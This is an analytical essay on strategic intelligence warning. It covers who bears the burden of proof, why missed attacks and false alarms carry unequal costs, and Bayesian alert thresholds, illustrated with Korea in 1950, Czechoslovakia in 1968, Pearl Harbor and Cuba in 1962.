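# Burden of Proof and Unequal Error Costs in Strategic Warning

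## Warning judgments and the two ways they go wrong

Strategic warning is a judgment that hostile action is likely or possible, given early enough for leaders to take countermeasures. Warning against surprise attack became a specialised branch of intelligence only after the Second World War, when leaders remembered Pearl Harbor and faced new long-range weapons. Two disputes recur in the subject. The first is about the burden of proof, and whether it falls on those who see a danger or those who see none. The second is about how to weigh the two kinds of error, since missing an attack and raising a false alarm seldom do equal harm.

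The American warning system grew out of lists of signs by which to judge Soviet intentions. After the communist coup in Prague in early 1948, British analysts sent Washington one such list for East Germany. American officials seem to have expanded it to 112 items, which London then cut to 81, according to Timothy Andrews Sayle's *The Origins of Indications Intelligence*. The US Army set up a committee to track such signs in May 1949. On 7 December 1950, eleven days after Chinese armies had struck American and allied forces in Korea, the intelligence agencies agreed that this committee's successor should be the government's only Watch Committee. The Department of the Army's *Watch Committee Terms of Reference* (1950) defined its mission as collecting, evaluating, analysing and reporting indications of hostile Soviet or communist intent, and set weekly meetings at the Pentagon. The committee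 lasted until 1975, by which time it had drawn some criticism, according to the CIA's *Changes in the Strategic Warning Mechanism* (1975). Its duties eventually passed to a National Intelligence Officer for Warning.

Cynthia Grabo, a senior researcher and writer for the committee throughout its existence, recorded what she had learned there in *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), which began as a classified textbook in the early 1970s, and in *Warning Intelligence* (1987), a short account for the public. Richard Betts, an American political scientist, studied why leaders who receive warnings so often fail to respond in time.

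### What a warning is made of

Tactical warning comes when an attack is under way, or so close that the attacking forces are already moving. Radar operators and front-line troops supply it to commanders who must react at once. Strategic warning can come weeks or months earlier. For Grabo, the important difference was what a leader can still do. With a week's notice, a government can negotiate, mobilise or move its ships, and may even prevent the attack, whereas tactical warning leaves almost no time to redeploy.

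The border between strategic and tactical warning is blurred. Grabo asked whether a warning issued in the early afternoon of 20 August 1968, hours before Soviet troops entered Czechoslovakia, would have been strategic or tactical, and left the question open. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, a review of the field from inside American intelligence, found writers who drew the line by time, by the breadth of the threat or by the rank of the person receiving the warning, and recommended phasing out both terms. He has a point about the labels, but whatever terms are used, most of the argument over proof and error costs depends on how much room for choice remains.

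Strategic warning also does not forecast the date of an attack. The Soviet Union mobilised some of the units that later invaded Czechoslovakia and sent them to the border on 7 and 8 May 1968, then held them ready for more than three months. An analyst who told leaders in May that an invasion was likely would have been right about the danger without helping them predict when it would come.

Analysts build these judgments from indicators and indications, which specialists distinguish carefully. An indicator is a step that an adversary would or might take before attacking, such as recalling reservists or moving ammunition forward. Analysts list these steps in advance. An indication is information suggesting that such a step is actually being taken, which may be a photograph, an agent's report, a diplomatic note or even the absence of something normal. For example, a report that reservists in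 one district have received their call-up papers is an indication.

A list of indications does not settle a warning judgment by itself. Even a great national mobilisation involves only a fraction of the items on a full list, and collectors can expect to observe only a fraction of those. Grabo said bluntly that ticking off items had never produced a warning and never would. Most indications fit more than one explanation. Troops may gather for an exercise, a bluff, a precaution or an attack, and the first weeks of each can look much alike from a distance.

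### The analyst, the leader and the four outcomes

Analysts judge the threat and warn leaders, who decide how to respond. Grabo held that a warning does not exist until it has reached the policymaker and he knows he has been warned. Her main example of leaders failing to respond to a warning is Korea in the autumn of 1950. American forces detected Chinese troops there on about 26 October. By 15 November the interagency committee then responsible for warning judgments had reached a conclusion that Grabo considered a substantial warning of major Chinese intervention, though it could have been louder and clearer. But nobody halted the advance towards the Yalu, the river on the Chinese border, or prepared defences against a large offensive before the Chinese launched one on 26 November.

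To judge whether that was a failure to warn, one has to separate what analysts wrote from what leaders ordered. For counting errors, an alert is an order that puts a countermeasure into effect. There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether there was an alert and whether there was an attack.

| | Leaders order an alert | Leaders order no alert |
|---|---|---|
| An attack is coming | Justified alert | Miss |
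| No attack is coming | False alarm | Justified calm |

A miss is an attack that comes when leaders have not ordered an alert. Korea in November 1950 was therefore a miss, regardless of what analysts had written. A false alarm is an alert that leaders order when no attack is coming. Both definitions depend on the leaders' order because a warning they do not act on neither protects anyone nor mobilises reservists, though a mistaken one may damage the analyst's credibility.

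Real cases do not always fit these categories, partly because the categories need a time limit. An alert over Czechoslovakia in early May 1968 was a false alarm if judged against the following six weeks but justified if judged against the following six months, so the choice of period can change an analyst's record. An alert may also deter the attacker, and a justified alert then looks the same from outside as a false one. Any historical tally of false alarms therefore probably includes some alerts that were justified.

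### Why fewer misses mean more false alarms

In an illustration with invented figures, analysts review the evidence once a week and grade it as quiet, mixed or alarming. When an attack is coming, the evidence is quiet in 10% of weeks, mixed in 30% and alarming in 60%. When none is coming, it is quiet in 80% of weeks, mixed in 15% and alarming in 5%. The grades are informative, but each one can occur whether or not an attack is coming. The example applies two rules for ordering an alert to 1,000 weekly reviews, 10 of which take place when an attack is coming.

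| Rule | Justified alerts | Misses | False alarms | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert only on alarming evidence | 6 | 4 | About 50 | 89% |
| Alert on mixed or alarming evidence | 9 | 1 | 198 | 96% |

Relaxing the rule prevents three misses but adds nearly 150 false alarms. Switching between the rules cannot reduce both errors, because they differ only in the threshold they apply to the same overlapping evidence. A critic who demands fewer surprises and fewer needless alerts is in effect asking for better evidence.

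Sometimes analysts can get better evidence. Grabo thought that the Americans could have avoided the Pearl Harbor disaster if they had used all their available reconnaissance to search for the Japanese task force. Such a search improves the trade-off between misses and false alarms because it helps analysts distinguish dangerous weeks from harmless ones. More information does not necessarily help, however, and Grabo also described crises in which the volume of reports overwhelmed analysts. At the moment of decision, the evidence is fixed, and reducing one kind of error increases the other.

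The table's last column shows that most alerts are false under either rule, even though alarming evidence is twelve times as common before an attack as at other times. This is because attacks are rare. In the example, 990 of the 1,000 weeks are harmless, and a small percentage of 990 outnumbers even a large percentage of 10. The assumption of 10 dangerous weeks is, if anything, too high. Grabo estimated that there were perhaps two real warning crises a decade, or two in about 520 weekly meetings if each crisis has a single decisive week, and some of those crises ended without an attack.

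Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability as evidence arrives, gives the general form:

odds of attack after the evidence = odds before × (how often such evidence appears when an attack is coming ÷ how often it appears when none is)

The bracketed quantity is called the likelihood ratio. In the example, the ratio for alarming evidence is 60% divided by 5%, or 12. Starting odds of 1 to 99 become 12 to 99, a probability of about 11%. The ratio would have to exceed 99 for the alert to be more likely right than wrong, and ambiguous troop movements will rarely produce one that high.

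So a long record of mostly false alarms does not show that the analysts were jumpy or incompetent, because good analysts watching for rare events will also produce one. But this arithmetic describes a watch kept through mostly quiet years, and the starting odds are quite different once a crisis is recognised. To illustrate the method, Grabo began with a 20% chance of an attack in force, 30% for a limited attack and 50% for none, which gives a 50% chance of some kind of attack. The same alarming evidence, with its likelihood ratio of 12, raises that probability to about 92%. Someone who dismisses a warning during a mobilisation because most warnings are false is applying the odds from quiet periods to a crisis.

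A later exercise applied Bayes' theorem to the evidence of 1950 and arrived at odds of 3 to 1 in favour of major Chinese intervention in Korea by mid-November. Grabo thought that the analysts who had done the most exhaustive research would have gone higher, perhaps to 5 to 1. Neither figure deserves too much trust. Grabo cautioned that retrospective studies tend to make the method look better than it is, because they cannot recreate the pressure on the analyst and may leave out the irrelevant reports he had to sort through. The inputs are also opinions, so two groups that start from different odds will tend to end with different odds. An analyst who dislikes where the calculation is heading can also adjust the next assessment until the answer feels right.

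### How likely, when to warn, when to act

Much confusion about warning comes from treating three questions as one: how likely an attack is, how likely it must be before an analyst warns, and how likely it must be before a leader acts.

Only evidence bears on how likely an attack is. An attack is not more likely because it would be catastrophic, or less likely because preparing for it would be expensive. An analyst issues a warning when the probability of attack reaches the warning threshold, and a leader orders a given countermeasure when it reaches the response threshold. Both thresholds are choices that depend on the consequences of errors as well as on the evidence.

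Pearl Harbor shows why the separation matters. Grabo argued that if analysts had judged in early December 1941 that a Japanese attack there was even 10% likely, commanders would probably have dispersed the fleet. One scale she reproduces, which matches percentages to the terms used in intelligence estimates, places 10% on the border between "improbable" and "near impossibility". An analyst who warned only of probable events would therefore have said nothing, and the admirals would have lost the chance to take a precaution they might well have thought worthwhile at those odds.

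She thought analysts would destroy their credibility if they always presented the worst case. A low warning threshold is defensible if analysts give the leader the probability along with the warning. A leader can use a message such as "unlikely, perhaps one chance in ten, and disastrous if it happens," but not if the analyst has inflated the one in ten to get attention or the leader stops reading at "unlikely."

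Each countermeasure also has its own response threshold. A diplomatic approach commits a government to little. Calling up reservists is expensive, alarms the public, and could provoke the attack it was meant to deter. A leader who puts the chance of attack at 20% might sensibly order the diplomatic approach and refuse to call up reservists, and the refusal would not show that he disbelieved his analysts.

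This is hard to reconcile with a common view of what warning is for. Proctor found that most writers count a warning as successful only if it persuades leaders to act, although the Defense Department's warning handbook also allows for a decision not to act. The handbook's version fits the division of labour better, since it makes the analyst answerable for the probability and the leader for what to do about it. The majority view is appealing after a case like Korea, where the analysts' judgment changed nothing. Taken strictly, however, it would mean that a warning failed even if a leader understood it, weighed it and reasonably declined to act, and it would give analysts a motive to overstate the odds.

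## Why warners should not have to prove an attack is coming

A leader can weigh a warning and reasonably decide not to act on it. But a leader who refuses to consider a warning until someone proves the attack is coming has set a test that no warning can pass. Much of Grabo's doctrine depends on this distinction.

### Burden of proof and standard of proof

The burden of proof determines who must make the case, and the standard of proof determines how strong the case must be. One can change without the other. In an English or American criminal trial, the prosecution carries the burden and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In most civil suits, the claimant also carries the burden but only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not.

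A government can leave the burden of proof on the analyst who sees a danger, but accept a one-in-ten chance as enough to justify a precaution with few drawbacks. Or it can order the precaution unless somebody shows that the danger is absent, which shifts the burden to those who doubt the warning. The choice matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it nearly always is about a coming attack, because then the side with the burden of proof loses.

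In her argument, Grabo writes of "proof" and of what analysts can "prove", often in quotation marks, but she does not use the phrase "burden of proof". She objects mainly to the standard officials set, which is a degree of proof that nobody could supply. She still leaves analysts with the heavy burden of making a case. James Williams, a former director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, wrote in his foreword to her book that warning presumes surprise and incomplete intelligence, yet requires exhaustive research to build the case. It is therefore a little loose to say that warners carry no burden of proof on this doctrine, because they must still make a case, even though it need not amount to proof.

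### Why nobody can supply the proof

An attack can't be proved in advance the way an eclipse can, because it depends on what people decide. In the last week of August 1939, nearly everyone saw that war was about to break out in Europe, but nobody could have proved it. Grabo would have called it nearly certain, but no more than that. The evidence was plentiful, but an adversary's leaders may not have decided yet, and they can change their minds after they do.

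A stolen order to attack is very strong evidence, but it proves only that somebody gave the order, which can still be withdrawn. Dates also change. Grabo's *Strategic Warning*, an article on the timing of attacks, cites a study of 162 operations with set dates, of which about 44% started late and 5% early. Commanders have moved a date merely because they thought the enemy had learned it. Political leaders may also keep a finished plan in reserve for weeks while they try to get what they want by threats.

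Grabo's next premise is that a warning is a hypothesis that "can be neither confirmed nor refuted until it is too late." American officials long assumed that the evidence would improve if leaders waited. But a 1966 national estimate held that intelligence was unlikely to warn of a probable Soviet intention to attack until a few hours beforehand, if at all.

Grabo thought the history of warfare showed that evidence of an attack usually doesn't get clearer as the attack approaches. Analysts can most easily see large movements of troops and supplies, which may begin months ahead. Staff conferences, inspections, the issue of ammunition and the final orders come later and leave few traces, so the last days before an attack can look like a lull. In 1945 the Japanese watched Soviet forces build up in the Far East for about seven months. They correctly concluded that the Soviet Union would attack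 and would be ready at any time after 1 August, but they had no immediate warning when the attack came on the night of 8 August. A defector or a well-placed agent can sometimes bring decisive news at the last moment, but no government can plan on having one.

If nobody can prove an attack before it happens, a leader who accepts only proof will get no warning. Grabo saw that the demand for proof also affected analysts well below the leader's office, who held back early, tentative papers when they expected officials to ask for proof. She admitted that such papers are often wrong. But they can also prompt collectors to look in the right place, so an agency that suppresses them may end up with less evidence as well as less warning.

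The demand is also lopsided, though she does not put it this way. Nobody can prove that an attack is *not* coming, for the same reasons. A leader who asks for proof of danger but not of safety has decided in advance to assume safety when the evidence is unclear, even if he thinks he is only being rigorous.

All this rules out certainty as the standard, but it does not tell a leader whether to act at 5% or 50%.

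### The comparison with a courtroom

Grabo compared warning to a trial. Facts and indications are like testimony, which a judge and jury still have to weigh, and the best-documented case does not always win a conviction. She listed reasons why a jury might doubt the case, most of which have counterparts in intelligence. Other witnesses may dispute the main witness's account, or nobody may have been able to find several important witnesses. The evidence may be circumstantial. The defendant may have a good reputation, no history of such acts and no clear motive. The judge may keep the jury from hearing some of the most important material.

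This is a good account of why strong evidence fails to persuade, but it would be a bad guide to how much evidence to require, and she did not offer it as one. Criminal courts deliberately set a high standard of proof because they hold that punishing an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go free. In warning terms, they tolerate misses to avoid false alarms. A government that adopted the same standard would be accepting surprise attacks to avoid needless alerts, which few leaders would choose if asked directly.

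Trials differ from warnings in other ways. A trial concerns something that has already happened, so the evidence once existed even if nobody has found it. A verdict is meant to be final, while a committee that meets every week can change its mind. Courts exclude much hearsay, but Grabo wanted analysts to take rumours seriously because some are early reports of real events. Acting on a warning can mean moving a fleet out of harbour, which punishes nobody. The search warrant is a closer legal parallel to a warning. A judge grants one on much less than proof of guilt, because a search does less harm than a prison sentence.

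The criminal standard becomes more relevant when the countermeasure would gravely harm the other side. Striking first because of a warning is much more like passing sentence than dispersing ships is, so a government should need a stronger case for it.

### Korea in October and November 1950

During China's intervention in Korea, the interagency committee gave its warning on 15 November, and the major Chinese offensive came on 26 November. Probably no one could have proved on the day of the warning that the offensive was coming.

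There was good evidence of what China was already doing. American and allied forces had taken Chinese prisoners and identified their units. Both Washington and the headquarters of General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in the field, accepted that China had built up large forces in Manchuria, although both underestimated their size. On 3 October Chinese officials had told the Indian ambassador in Beijing that China would enter the war if American and United Nations forces crossed the 38th parallel, the old line between the two Koreas. In early November Chinese propaganda shifted to all-out support for the North.

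None of this proved that a massive offensive was coming. Grabo recalled that even the people who thought one highly probable were perplexed by the delay and found no conclusive evidence of when it would begin. Years later, she still could not establish when China had decided or why it had waited. She suspected military reasons, including a wish to draw more troops into a trap near the Yalu, but said she could not prove it. Analysts in 1950 could hardly have proved what China intended when that proof was still missing decades later.

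The retrospective odds of 3 to 1 for major intervention amount to a probability of 75%, and Grabo's own 5 to 1 to about 83%. Both meet the civil standard of proof, which requires only better than even odds, but fall well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt, since even the higher figure leaves one chance in six that no major intervention was coming. A commander who insisted on proof beyond reasonable doubt would have kept advancing, while one who trusted the estimate and applied the civil standard would have had eleven days to halt or dig in. Retrospective odds deserve suspicion, but these would have to be very wrong to change that conclusion.

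It is much less clear that a demand for proof caused the disaster. Grabo conceded that nobody can say who read the judgment of 15 November or who believed it. She blamed other things, including China specialists who expected an attack on Taiwan instead, a general reluctance to believe that China would fight American troops, and officials' awe of MacArthur, who was unwilling to take guidance from Washington.

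The analysts had also been wrong only weeks before. President Truman and MacArthur met on Wake Island on 15 October, each with an assessment that Chinese intervention was unlikely. According to Grabo, in the week before the first contact with Chinese troops, the warning committee stated officially that it was increasingly probable that China had decided against open intervention. North Korean resistance was collapsing, and officials in Washington reasoned that China had missed its chance to intervene. A lower standard of proof would have helped little in those weeks, because the analysts' own estimate of the likelihood of intervention was falling.

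### Why analysts warn too little

In Grabo's three decades in intelligence, analysts habitually stayed calm and avoided strong words, so much so that the recipient might have to read between the lines to discover that he was being warned. They softened in writing what they would say freely in private, adding a "possibly" or two for safety. She thought people outside intelligence were gravely mistaken when they supposed, as they often did, that analysts warn too readily to be on the safe side.

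She attributed most of this to the fear of being wrong and to how officials assign blame. An analyst who predicts an attack that does not come has made a visible mistake, while one who misses a real attack can always say there was not enough evidence, which is hard to disprove. After the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, she asked a very competent officer who had held an important supervisory post during the crisis why the agencies had not judged an invasion even probable, given all the information they had. He said it was the fear of being wrong, and she agreed.

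Other pressures also discouraged warning. Reluctance to alarm superiors seemed to grow with rank. Grabo noted in her shorter account that rigorous academic training could add to the reluctance to warn, because researchers learn to distrust conclusions that later evidence may overturn. Agencies also held back when they thought leaders would not or should not act. Grabo was almost certain that this had muted the spring 1950 warnings of a North Korean attack.

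According to Grabo, most warning specialists would rather alert leaders several times in error than fail to alert them once when the attack is real. They argued that it would have been better to forecast China's intervention wrongly than to help bring on the disaster by saying too little. This is sensible if a miss does many times as much harm as a false alarm. But the specialists do not bear the consequences of the alerts, and Grabo herself observed that it is much easier to conclude that an attack is coming when somebody else has to do something about it.

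Her evidence here is recollection, with no count of warnings given and withheld, and a warning specialist has an obvious interest in claiming that analysts are too timid about warning. The incentive she describes is still believable. It is also perverse, because analysts suffer more for false alarms than for missed attacks, even though missed attacks do the country more harm.

### What a warner still owes the leader

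Analysts who do not have to prove that an attack is coming can protect themselves by warning of every possible one. An analyst who writes "we cannot totally discount an attack" can claim afterwards to have foreseen whatever happened, but the reader learns nothing. Grabo granted that this complaint about such wording is right in most cases. It is right because, if the sentence appears as often in harmless weeks as before attacks, its likelihood ratio is 1, and reading it should not change the reader's odds of an attack.

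She made an exception for the gravest dangers. If the agencies officially stated that a nuclear attack on the United States within the month could not be discounted, that would be extremely ominous, because they do not write such things and did not do so even during the Cuban missile crisis. But the phrase has that force only while it stays rare, and a numerical probability would still give the leader more information.

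A related worry is that any fear will qualify as a warning once nobody has to prove it. Something close to this happened in 1968, when many of the people most surprised by the invasion of Czechoslovakia became the most alarmed that Romania would be next. One senior official said that the agencies had been wrong not to take the worst case over Czechoslovakia and must now take it over Romania. Yet there was almost no sign of a Soviet build-up on the Romanian border, and no sign of extra Soviet troops moving into Hungary or of any entering Bulgaria. The alarm still lasted a long time. Grabo, who generally wanted bolder warnings, thought the evidence came nowhere near justifying this one.

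Her remedy was for analysts to research exhaustively and state a probability. They should review all the available information, going back months, before making a judgment, and leaders should be wary of anyone, however senior, who offers an opinion without doing so. In 1962, one group of analysts worked on the Soviet Union and Berlin and another on Latin America. For the most part, neither group saw that Moscow's apparent expectation of a Berlin settlement that year might be connected to Cuba.

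She also proposed five questions to put to the evidence:

- Are the adversary's leaders committed to the objective?
- Could military force achieve it?
- Do they have the forces, or are they building them up on the scale that their own doctrine requires?
- Have they run out of political options?
- Is the risk low, or at least tolerable to them?

Romania in 1968 failed on the forces alone.

Stating a probability also brings disagreements into the open. She said it was not unusual for one analyst to put the chance of an attack at 60 to 80%, a second at 35 to 45%, and a third at 10 to 20%. When they had to explain their estimates, they might discover that some of them had never seen evidence the others thought vital. She did not much care whether the final figure was 65% or 75%.

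This answers the worry only in part. Exhaustive research is a standard of effort, and an analyst can meet it and still put the chance of attack at 2%. The standard screens out idle fears but doesn't settle which of the serious ones deserve a response. It could even become another demand for proof, since in a crisis there is always one more report to check. Grabo knew this, and wrote that analysts should reach some conclusion today because tomorrow may be too late. Anyone who follows both pieces of advice will have to stop researching before feeling ready.

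Leaders may fairly ask warners for their reasons. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that produced America's national estimates, found that officials trusted estimates less than factual reference work, probably in part because they felt they could speculate just as well themselves. They are likely to respond the same way to a probability given without reasons. Grabo wanted leaders to ask who disagreed and on what facts, and thought that a few good questions from them did more than any amount of diligence by their subordinates. Analysts can answer such questions even though they cannot prove what another government will do.

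Leaders do sometimes need proof, as Grabo said. In a September 1962 national estimate, analysts judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put strategic missiles in Cuba. Grabo concluded that President Kennedy could not have acted even if they had judged it likely. To confront Moscow and justify himself to the world, he needed hard evidence that the missiles were in Cuba or on their way. But this was a question about present facts, which reconnaissance could settle. A later Bayesian exercise put the odds at more than 3 to 1 against missiles in mid-September and about even by the end of the first week of October, a week before their discovery. Those odds were more than enough to justify looking harder, though not to justify a confrontation.

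Leaders should question the people who are *not* worried just as closely. Grabo described a favourite way of discrediting a warning, which is to find a harmless explanation for each indication, however implausible. But if five unrelated indications each have an even chance of being harmless, the chance that all five are harmless is only about 3%. A single military exercise could explain all five, but then the sceptic should produce some evidence of an exercise.

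That would shift part of the burden, and some official advice has taken the same approach. Davis (2003), in *Strategic Warning*, a paper for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, cited a 1998 commission on the ballistic missile threat, chaired by Donald Rumsfeld. The commission had urged policymakers to press analysts who might be dismissing dangers simply because they lacked hard evidence or a clear precedent. Davis held that inconclusive evidence can be enough for an accomplished analyst. He also wanted to judge warning by the damage it helps to limit, not by the accuracy of its predictions. On that view proof matters even less, since a householder can sensibly fit good locks without knowing which night a burglar will come. The commission's advice is easy to abuse, though, because finding nothing after a hard search is some evidence that the danger is absent, as the dispute over Iraq's weapons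 would show.

### Plans that wait for certainty

The demand for proof can be written into a military plan as well as come from a sceptical leader. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, described a planning session at which an American officer suggested defining "unambiguous warning", the clear signal of war on which such plans may depend. Everyone agreed that the plan should define the term, but each officer offered a definition that the others rejected, and after more than 90 minutes their views were, if anything, further apart.

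Copple criticises a scheme in which warning becomes clearer as war approaches, passing from strategic to "ambiguous" and, in the last days, to "unambiguous". She found a growing belief in Washington, below the most senior ranks, that unambiguous warning will always arrive in time for final preparations. But it may not arrive at all, or nobody may recognise it. She therefore wants plans that take effect on ambiguous warning, judged by the adversary's posture and readiness for war. This adds to Grabo's argument, because an officer who is willing to act on probabilities may still have a plan that gives him nothing to do until he is certain.

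Copple's evidence does not fit her thesis neatly. Her two main cases are Israel in 1973, which had counted on 48 hours of clear notice, and Pearl Harbor. On 27 November 1941, the US Navy warned that Japanese forces seemed ready for a sudden aggressive move in any direction, but by her account the two commanders in Hawaii waited for something clearer. On the morning of the attack, radar operators on Oahu reported approaching aircraft at 7:02. The officer who took the call assumed they were American bombers and told the operators to disregard them.

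But she also records that naval analysts in Hawaii expected the Japanese to strike Malaya, and that one intelligence officer took the silence of Japan's carriers to mean they were still in home waters. These men were looking for the attack somewhere else more than they were holding out for proof of an attack on Hawaii. Relaxing the standard of proof helps only when someone already considers the danger a serious possibility.

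Copple also does not explain which ambiguous warnings should trigger a plan. An army that deployed at every ambiguous sign would exhaust itself and its budget. Planners who stop requiring "unambiguous" warning need another standard, and the obvious candidate is a response threshold for each measure.

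## How unequal error costs set the probability for an alert

A leader who sets a response threshold has to compare two losses. The avoidable loss from a false alarm, F, is how much worse off the country is for having ordered an alert when no attack was coming. The avoidable loss from a miss, M, is how much worse off it is for not having ordered an alert when an attack was coming. The error-cost ratio is M divided by F.

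### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability of attack. A leader who orders an alert risks a false alarm, so his expected loss from error is (1 − p) × F. If he stays calm he risks a miss, and the expected loss is p × M. The alert is the better choice when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

alert when p > F ÷ (F + M)

The alert threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. It falls to 16.7% if a miss is five times as bad, to 4.8% if it is 20 times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

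The formula also shows what a demand for proof implies about costs. A leader who won't order an alert until he is 95% sure of an attack is behaving as if a false alarm were 19 times as bad as a miss. A leader who thinks an attack is 10% likely and refuses to disperse the fleet is treating a miss as at most nine times as bad as a needless dispersal. He may be right, but his critics can ask him to defend that ratio.

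M must count only the loss that an alert would avoid. Suppose a surprise attack would do 30 units of damage, the same attack on alerted forces would do 9, and the alert itself costs 1. The total loss is then 30 after a miss and 10 after a justified alert, so M is 20 and the threshold is 4.8%. If the alert would only cut the damage to 24, M falls to 5 and the threshold rises to 16.7%, even though a surprise attack would still do 30 units of damage.

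Lives, money and diplomatic damage are hard to put on one scale, and nobody can do it exactly. F, the cost of a false alarm, is also larger than the money spent on the alert, because a false alarm can provoke an adversary or make people less likely to believe later warnings.

### How strong the evidence must be

The same rule can be written in terms of evidence. A probability above F ÷ (F + M) means odds of attack above F ÷ M, and Bayes' theorem gives the odds as the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. So:

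alert when the likelihood ratio > prior odds against attack × (F ÷ M)

This is the decision rule of signal detection theory, which deals with choices where a real signal and mere noise can produce the same observation. If the chance of attack before the latest evidence is 2%, the prior odds are 49 to 1 against, and the rule gives these figures:

| M : F | Response threshold | Likelihood ratio needed | False alarms among alerts ordered right at the threshold |
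|---|---|---|---|
| 20 : 1 | 4.8% | 2.45 | 20 of 21 |
| 5 : 1 | 16.7% | 9.8 | 5 of 6 |

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, evidence that is two and a half times as likely before an attack as at other times is enough to justify an alert. A leader who acts at that threshold will be wrong 20 times out of 21, and the 20 false alarms will together do as much harm as the one miss he avoids. Some alerts will rest on stronger evidence, so his overall record should be somewhat better.

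Alerting more often can increase total losses even when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. In the earlier illustration of 1,000 weekly reviews, an attack was coming in 1% of weeks. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 unit and a miss as a loss of 20, the evidence needs a likelihood ratio of at least 4.95 to justify an alert. Alarming evidence, with a ratio of 12, meets that standard, but mixed evidence, with a ratio of 2, does not. Alerting only on alarming evidence loses about 130 units over the 1,000 weeks. Alerting on mixed evidence as well loses 218, more than the 200 lost by never alerting. The looser rule beats the stricter one only if a miss is at least 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

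In a recognised crisis the result reverses. If the chance of attack is already 50% and a missed attack is judged 20 times as bad as a false alarm, an alert requires a likelihood ratio of only one-twentieth. Even a quiet week, with a ratio of one-eighth, would leave the chance of attack at 11%, which is high enough that the leader should keep the alert in force.

### Paying for one step at a time

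Leaders rarely face a single choice between full alert and none. For each further measure, the rule becomes:

take the next step when p > its added cost ÷ the added loss it averts

This is the same formula, because the cost of the step is F and the damage it would avert in an attack, before subtracting that cost, is F + M.

Cochrane (1992), in *Warning and Surprise*, a paper by an American army colonel at the National War College, recommended a graduated response of this kind, with rising levels of warning triggering rising levels of preparation. He did not say how to choose the levels. The formula does, as these invented figures show:

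| Step | Added cost | Added loss averted if an attack comes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall crews and fly more reconnaissance | 0.05 | 5 | 1% |
| Disperse ships and aircraft | 0.45 | 9 | 5% |
| Call up reservists | 6 | 20 | 30% |

If staff officers offer the three steps only as a package, a leader weighs a total cost of 6.5 against an averted loss of 34, so his threshold is about 19%. At a 10% chance of attack he would do nothing, although the first two steps are well worth taking. At 20% he would order everything, including a call-up that costs 6 and averts an expected loss of only 4.

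Grabo thought policymakers were probably most receptive to early, tenuous warnings when they could respond with little risk or expense, such as through a diplomatic initiative. She expected them to be much less responsive if they had to redeploy forces or call up reservists. That pattern is reasonable under this arithmetic, provided the leader does take the low-risk, inexpensive steps. But the arithmetic holds only if each step helps without the next one, which is not always the case, since calling up half of a ship's crew, for example, may achieve very little.

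### What waiting gains and loses

The formula compares alerting now with not alerting, but a leader can also wait for another report. Suppose the chance of attack is 10%, a false alarm carries a loss of 1 and a miss carries a loss of 20. Alerting now has an expected loss of 0.9, because the alert has a 90% chance of being false. If the leader waits a week, he or she can read the next graded report and alert unless it is quiet. With the likelihoods used earlier, waiting cuts the expected loss to 0.38, as long as no attack comes during that week.

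The drawback of waiting is that an attack, if one is coming, may arrive before the delayed alert can take effect. Each ten percentage points of that risk add 0.18 to the expected loss, so waiting is better only if the risk is below about 29%. A leader with a month to spare should probably wait for the report, but one whose forces need ten days to deploy against an enemy who is nearly ready should not.

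Governments tend to use up this time without deciding to. Cochrane pointed out that an attacker starts preparing before analysts notice, and continues while they seek confirmation, their superiors ask how they know, and the leader consults other departments. He wanted planners to count backwards from the moment an attack becomes possible and work out how much notice their forces need, instead of assuming a convenient figure. Taking a few cheap steps early shortens the remaining preparation, so it is safer to wait before taking the expensive ones.

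All this assumes that the next report will be informative. Jack Zlotnick, a former CIA analyst, explained in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* why late evidence often isn't. He imagined a large country threatening a small neighbour. After weeks of grim warnings, shrill propaganda and military alerts, nobody still believes that the large country means no harm. Either it will invade, or it is applying extreme pressure and will stop short of invading. It would move troops to the border in either case, so when the troops move, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds of invasion barely change.

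This offers one explanation for Grabo's observation that evidence often fails to get clearer as an attack approaches. In the example above, a report with a likelihood ratio of 1 would not change the leader's estimate of the probability of an attack, and he would have less time to respond. Waiting makes sense when he expects a particular observation that could distinguish between the two explanations, such as a photograph of a suspected missile site, but not when he expects only more troop movements of the kind he has already seen.

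Old evidence also loses value during the delay. In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders said publicly that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Zlotnick observed that no analyst would treat such an assurance as a permanent commitment, because governments reconsider their decisions.

### Cuba in September and October 1962

Grabo reported a retrospective Bayesian analysis of the Cuban evidence that shows how these thresholds would have worked. Zlotnick's *A Theorem for Prediction* describes a 1967 CIA exercise with almost exactly the same results. The exercise's starting odds for January 1962 were 10 to 1 against strategic missiles in Cuba. By then more than 200 reports from agents and refugees had alleged missiles there, but aerial photography had confirmed none of them, and the Soviet Union had never sent strategic missiles to any foreign country.

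The analysts then gave each new piece of evidence a likelihood ratio and a reliability rating. They judged signs of friction between Havana and Moscow slightly less likely if missiles were on their way, and set the ratio at 1 to 1.2. A Cuban, Che Guevara by one account, had described NATO's bases as a belt around the Soviet Union and said that in September Cuba would be its buckle. The analysts gave this a ratio of 1.5 to 1 but a reliability of only 0.5. In the simpler version of the method, they raised the ratio to the power of the reliability, which reduces 1.5 to about 1.2. Each item of this kind changed the odds only a little, but together the evidence up to mid-September multiplied them by about 3.3, and evidence from the next three weeks multiplied them by a further 3.

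| | January | Mid-September | End of first week of October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds against missiles | 10 to 1 | 3 to 1 | Even |
| Probability of missiles | 9% | 25% | 50% |
| A measure is worth taking if M : F exceeds | 10 : 1 | 3 : 1 | 1 : 1 |

If missing the missiles would do 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, a precaution was worth taking on the January odds, before any of the year's evidence had come in. Extra reconnaissance may well have met that condition, even allowing for the risk of losing an aircraft. A confrontation was barely worth considering in October if acting on a false alarm would do as much harm as missing the missiles. The September estimate that missiles were unlikely could therefore be a fair reading of the evidence and still be a poor reason to look less hard.

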